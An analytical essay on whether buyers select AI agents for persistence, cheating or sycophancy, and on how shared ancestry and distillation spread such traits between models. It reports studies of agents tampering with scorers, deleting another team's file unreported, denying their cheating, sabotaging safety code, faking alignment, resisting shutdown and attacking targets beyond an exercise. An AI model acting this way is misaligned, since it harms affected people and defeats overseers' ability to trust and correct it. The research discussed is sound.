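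None of these figures measures the tendency to keep going. METR says its horizon describes how hard a task is, and it would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cai and colleagues' test of persistence requires an agent to find many fairly easy items, which is the sort of work METR leaves out. A long horizon still requires some persistence, at least when the instructions are to finish, because an agent that gives up halfway through a 20-hour task fails it. But a rising horizon does not show that persistence is rising as fast.

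Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR's reviewers look for runs in which an agent exploited the scoring and re-score them where necessary. According to AISI, such behaviour significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Progress without selection

Training methods, rather than buyers' choices, could explain both longer horizons and more agreeable assistants. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, and code is easy to check. Developers may also want long-running agents for their own research.

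To find selection by users, we need to see them move between products. Let xᵢ be product i's share of use and zᵢ the value of some trait, with primes for the values a year later. If the same products are on sale throughout, the change in the average trait that users encounter splits exactly into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)zᵢ + Σ xᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

The first sum comes from users switching products and the second from developers changing the products. Suppose two agents each have half the market, and one finishes 70% of its jobs and the other 50%. If a tenth of all users move to the better agent, the average completion rate across users rises from 60% to 62%. If both developers then improve their agents by 10 points, the average reaches 72%, and only 2 of the 12 points gained come from users' choices.

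The split can understate buyers' influence, because a developer may improve an agent to keep customers who never leave. But it does show which evidence matters, namely how people use agents and when they switch.

### How long users let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its main measure was turn length, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

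The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that the models' growing ability did not cause it alone, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product probably contributed. This is plausible, but smoothness is weak evidence by itself, because better models would also produce a smooth increase if users adopted each one over several weeks.

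Experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust that builds gradually, but part of the difference may arise because users who approve everything automatically are more likely to keep using the agent. If a fifth of new users always did this, the rest never did, and nobody changed habits, the share would still reach 40% at 750 sessions if the first group were about 2.7 times as likely as the others to get that far. Following the same people over time would show how much each explanation contributes to the rise.

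Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to supervise by watching and stepping in, while newer users approve one action at a time. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, so some users do penalise an agent that carries on too long. Users can't interrupt an agent that has already stopped, so interruptions don't capture complaints about agents stopping too soon and give a one-sided picture of how much persistence users want.

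Claude Code often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its reasons for stopping included offering a choice between approaches (35%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). Rewarding uninterrupted work would discourage all of these stops, but an agent that skipped the last two kinds would exceed its permissions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so it is deliberately selecting against persistence in this respect.

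Anthropic also argues that agents could already handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while the 42 minutes is elapsed time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which is much closer to 42 minutes.

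Better evidence comes from use by Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, people who build the product are not typical customers, and a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

These records show that people use the autonomy available to them, and demand for such agents has grown. A later study by Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. But everyone in the data had already chosen Claude Code. Finding out whether they would leave it for a more persistent rival requires data on several companies' models.

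### Switching, loyalty and price

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to hundreds of models. They found a rise in agentic use, along with a great deal of coding and, less predictably, role-play. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models on the platform.

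*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured this turnover in data up to April 2026. It counted how many of the ten models and ten makers with the highest customer spending were still in the top ten some weeks later.

| Weeks later | Models still in the top ten | Makers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 92% |
| 8 | 50% | 87% |
| 12 | 35% | 80% |

The figures for models fit a constant rate of loss almost perfectly. If 30% drop out every four weeks, 49% remain after eight weeks and 34% after twelve. At that rate, only about 1% of today's leading models would still be in the top ten after a year. The 12-week figure for makers implies that about 38% of them would remain after a year. These extrapolations are rough because the retention figures cover only 90 days, but they suggest that forecasters can predict several times further ahead for a company than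 for one of its models.

Individual customers seem much less inclined to move between models. Only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing number of firms used several models, but most still relied mainly on one. They interpret this as firms experimenting before they settle on a favourite. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early groups of users stayed with a model far longer than later arrivals did. Those users may have found the first model that could do the job they needed, or early adopters may be more committed.

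Buyers also tend to move to more capable models. The blogger asator (2026), in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the newer version of Demirer and colleagues' paper, which reports that the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Developers usually sell each new model under its own name, so much of this rise must come from customers choosing different models. The rise belongs mainly to the first sum in the equation above and is the clearest sign of selection by buyers in these records.

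Prices fell at the same time. The newer version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. Open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones but have not driven them out of the market. The 2025 version estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would multiply use by about 2.1 and raise total spending by 7%.

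A more persistent agent works for longer and so uses more tokens. If it needs twice as many tokens for the same result, the effective price of the job doubles, and at a price elasticity near one, customers would buy about half as many jobs. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, terse agents won for much the same reason. Real buyers will pay for longer runs only if the extra work noticeably improves the result.

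Switching models is easier on this platform than in a typical market. As *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains, all the platform's models share one interface, and developers can name fallback models that take over automatically, so some switches involve no new decision. It is also unclear from the usage records why customers switched, since a new model may be more capable, faster, cheaper and more persistent all at once. None of these studies measured persistence, so they show that buyers in this market could select for it quickly, but not that they have. Researchers could look for such selection by adding each model's score on a test such as Cai and colleagues' to a statistical model of switching that already includes price, speed and time horizon.

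### Differences in cheating

If more persistent agents are also more willing to break rules, buyers who reward finished work might get more cheating without wanting it. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the rates vary widely between models. The table gives some of these rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

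| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

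With five repeats of each variant, Gray Swan must have run every model at least 125 times. If it ran GPT-6.2 Astra exactly 125 times, one case of cheating would give a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 4.4%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but sampling error can't explain a gap between 1% and 63%.

GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models on sale and has the lowest cheating rate, so a company can compete without accepting frequent cheating. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that the developer's methods matter a great deal. Other factors matter too, since Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other and one cheated more than twice as often as the other.

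AISI reached a similar conclusion from its cybersecurity tests. All five models it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones. Capability and cheating therefore seem to be only weakly correlated, or at least the correlation seems easy for developers to change. AISI did not measure persistence separately, so its results don't show whether the agents that are slowest to give up also cheat most.

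The spread also doesn't show that competition is penalizing models that cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the market despite its cheating rate. A single set of scores can't show whether honest models are gaining customers, and selection in either direction could be weak or slow. The spread does show that models differ enough for buyers to select on cheating, if they can see the differences.

A low score on one test may also miss other kinds of cheating. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same family, in a simulated cybersecurity exercise with the filters that normally block attacks switched off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI may have corrected this in the two months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Even so, a forecast that OpenAI's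 agents would keep becoming better behaved could fail in a field such as security if it were based only on ordinary office and coding tasks.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Cheating on some training tasks may also change how an agent behaves on other tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. The researchers first gave a language model documents describing several such tricks, for example making a program exit early with a code that signals success. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to the tricks.

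At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to behave worse on unrelated tests, although the training didn't reward this. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent, so a company that judged the model by its conversations would have missed the problem.

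When the model was told in the training prompt that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated on the coding tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Developers can therefore weaken the link between cheating and other misconduct with a small change to the training prompt.

The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks vulnerable to them. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, gives some support using a different method. Taylor's team trained models to imitate more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a crude scoring rule. GPT-4.1 then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including trying to avoid being shut down.

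Customers' choices may therefore cause harm indirectly. If customers reward agents for apparent success, and developers train agents on tasks where tricks can produce it, those agents may become less trustworthy in settings no customer had considered.

### Shortcuts that buyers can't see

Whether buyers favour cheating depends heavily on what they notice. Unfinished work is obvious, while a shortcut can look exactly like success. Suppose an honest agent finishes 80% of its jobs and admits failure on the rest. A rival properly finishes only 76%, fakes success on 20% and admits failure on 4%. Let d be the share of fakes that the buyer catches, and suppose that each one caught costs the buyer as much as k completed jobs are worth. The rival will seem better per hundred jobs if

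76 + 20(1 − d) − 20dk > 80, or equivalently d(1 + k) < 0.8.

If the buyer treats a fake as an ordinary failure (k = 0), the rival looks better unless the buyer catches more than 80% of its fakes. If each discovered fake loses the buyer the value of seven completed jobs, through repairs and lost trust, catching more than 10% is enough to make the honest agent look better. High stakes can therefore protect honest agents even when checking is imperfect, provided that the buyer bears the loss. In Gray Swan's example of the deleted file, another team would bear the loss, and the person who wanted more space might be satisfied.

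Buyers can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when questioned, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Many models' written reasoning also contained no sign of the cheating. AISI's figures are lower bounds, because the program it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. A small company that buys a coding agent will usually have much weaker detection tools.

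Existing safeguards limit the harm but don't remove the incentive. Anthropic estimated that 80% of agents' actions through its API came from systems with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, where a shortcut is probably harder to spot. Anthropic regards its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

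Software is also the easiest work for buyers to check, because they can test a program before they rely on it. It accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions in Anthropic's data. For legal or financial work, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it. Buyers will still see at once when an agent leaves a contract half drafted, so the pressure for persistence should be just as strong. The pressure against hidden shortcuts will be weaker unless insurers, auditors or independent testers give buyers the information they lack.

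## Shared ancestry: when similar models are not independent evidence

The seven agents that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one company usually share methods and training data, and sometimes weights, so these seven results may be little better as evidence than two would be. Conlon and Schwardmann found sycophancy in all 102 models they tested, but those results may not be independent either. When rival models share a trait, competition may have favoured it in each of them separately, or it may have arisen by accident in one model and spread to the others through reused weights or copied answers.

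### Counting origins instead of models

Biologists used to compare species as if each were an independent data point. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed that this can be badly misleading. In one example, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. An ordinary analysis finds a significant relationship between two traits, but it comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. The data contain closer to 3 independent points than to 40.

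Imagine six AI models that all flatter their users. Developers made models A, B, C and D by further training (fine-tuning) the same parent model, and built E and F from scratch. Assume that, without selection, half of all newly built models would flatter. If the six models were independent, the probability that all of them would flatter would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so their flattery would be good evidence that something favours the trait. But if the parent already flattered, A to D inherited the trait, and it arose only three times, in the parent, E and F. The probability is then (1/2)³, or 12.5%, and chance remains a reasonable explanation.

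If the parent did not flatter, however, A to D must each have acquired the trait after they separated, which gives six origins. Lenski's twelve bacterial populations count as replicates for the same reason, even though they all descend from one clone. Counting origins therefore requires testing the parent as well as its descendants.

For traits that vary by degree, Felsenstein proposed comparing relatives with each other. The difference between A and B depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between two models in another family. To find out whether flattery attracts users, a researcher could check in many such pairs whether the more flattering model has more users. But in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) simulated two unrelated traits that both jumped once, on the same branch of the tree,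 and Felsenstein's method often still showed a significant relationship. A company that launched a warmer model and a large advertising campaign in the same month could mislead researchers in the same way.

Felsenstein allowed one exception. Ancestry doesn't matter if traits respond almost instantly to present conditions. An assistant's tone may respond nearly that fast when its developer is paying attention. For example, OpenAI withdrew the update that made its assistant flatter users within days of releasing it. A trait that nobody measures is more likely to stay as the developer inherited it.

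### Family trees of open models

Developers who publish their models often state which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these statements to build family trees from the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models across five generations.

The researchers compared the models' metadata, short records of features such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, and siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings differ by two sets of changes and a child differs from its parent by only one. The children must therefore be changing in the same direction. If 80% of a parent's children drop the same feature, a child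 matches its parent on that feature 20% of the time, but two siblings match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Several traits drifted consistently:

- Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 inheritances, mostly from restrictive commercial licences towards more open ones. A single ordering of the licences accounted for the direction of 84% of the changes.
- Derived models listed fewer languages than their parents and moved towards English.
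- Documentation shrank to roughly half its length and relied more on templates.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure explains some of this drift. However, about 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, probably by the software that developers use for fine-tuning. One widely used tool can change thousands of models in the same way without anyone preferring the result. Metadata also cannot show whether behaviour such as sycophancy drifts.

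### Finding undeclared relatives

Companies that sell closed models seldom say what they built them from. When the weights are available, researchers can compare them directly, as *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) did to confirm that Mistral's Miqu-70B was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Other methods need only a model's replies. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses them to infer family trees, and *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to test whether one model derives from another. *Stemma* (2026) also tests for descent, but it requires more detailed access to the suspected parent and assumes that the possible descendant's provider isn't trying to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that the similarity of two models' outputs is not always a reliable guide to descent.

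Such methods can also become circular, because a method that relies on overall similarity could mistake two assistants for relatives when both flatter only because users like flattery. Details that no buyer cares about are better evidence of shared ancestry. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Related models shared particular rare answers unusually often. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was a relative, compared with about 43 expected if families shared only a general tendency to give uncommon answers. The signal was too weak to link any single pair of models.

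### Distillation as heredity between companies

A trait can also pass between companies that share no weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which may belong to a competitor. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

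Students inherit only some of their teachers' traits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that almost always refused requests containing a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities for each next token could pick up much more. Broad properties survived training on text better. A teacher's general habit of agreeing should therefore pass to a student more easily than flattery that appears only with 2% of users, because few of the copied answers would contain that flattery.

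### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that students can also inherit misaligned behaviour this way.

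Cloud and colleagues found this transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model, the model as it is before a developer trains it to be an assistant. They also gave a mathematical reason. When two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs, even on unrelated material, tends to move its weights in the direction the other's weights moved.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer doesn't require a shared base but is much stronger with one. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the runs in which the student favoured that animal more than every comparison student did.

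| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These were small models, and the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when they removed the prompt. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, but Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they retrained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

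More training data can partly make up for a student having a different base model from its teacher. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed all such names from its outputs. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of these outputs then ranked GPT first as its own identity. No GPT model had taught this student, which is also a reason not to infer a model's descent from what it calls itself.

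Rival companies usually train their own base models, so subliminal learning probably matters most within a company, when one version of a model produces training data for the next. Removing flattering answers from that data might not stop the next version from learning to flatter. Sycophancy can spread between companies without subliminal learning, because a model trained to imitate another model's flattering answers learns to flatter from the answers themselves.

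### How alike rival models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

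Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, because even unrelated models tend to choose some of the same wrong answers. Shared ancestry may also explain less of the agreement than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models and found almost no relationship between how far apart two models were on PhyloLM's family tree and how often they made the same mistakes.

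Whatever the cause, correlated errors reduce the amount of independent evidence. If n models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to nine models that judged the same texts. Its results correspond to an r of about 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6.

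Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, though researchers dispute how similar. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues instead found one dominant idea and many rare ones. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river. They also objected that the original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Even among pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, 20% to 32% passed the study's similarity threshold. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remained.

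Parikh avoids this problem by using one-word answers, which either match or don't. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time, while only 31% of people in an earlier survey gave that answer first. The most common answer was more dominant among models than among people in 18 of 20 categories, though the people were American students from around 2004.

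Much of this sameness seems to come from the human writing that all developers train on. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich to the data for a base model's first round of assistant training. The trained model did not use it, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model started using an implausible metaphor only after five to seven copies were added. Later training can still matter a lot. In Parikh's census, two DeepSeek models with the same base had different favourite answers in 40 of the 96 categories.

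Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five model families from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content and style. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, even as each model became more repetitive. But in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), models chose which sentences in a document to highlight, and agreement rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement between human readers was 0.040. Models may be converging on which content they pick out as important while diverging in wording and layout. Neither study measured sycophancy or persistence.

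### What inheritance does to a forecast

An inherited trait can last without giving any advantage. If each generation of descendants has a probability m of losing it and never regains it, the share that still has it after k generations is

(1 − m)^k.

If a behaviour changed as often as licences do on Hugging Face, the chance of it changing in each generation (m) would be 0.15, and 44% of models would still have it after five generations. A forecaster who saw it in nearly half of a large model family might wrongly conclude that users wanted it.

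When a popular base model has a fault, every company that builds on it may also ship that fault without choosing it. Buying from several suppliers then offers less protection than it appears to. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so not all of this agreement was a mistake.

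The 102 sycophantic models came from 17 companies, so common descent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if those companies amounted to only five independent origins, each with a 50% chance of producing sycophancy, all five would produce it only 3% of the time. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but shared training methods could still make every assistant sycophantic whether or not customers want that. Whether the cause is customer demand or training methods, the next assistant built by the usual methods will probably be sycophantic too.
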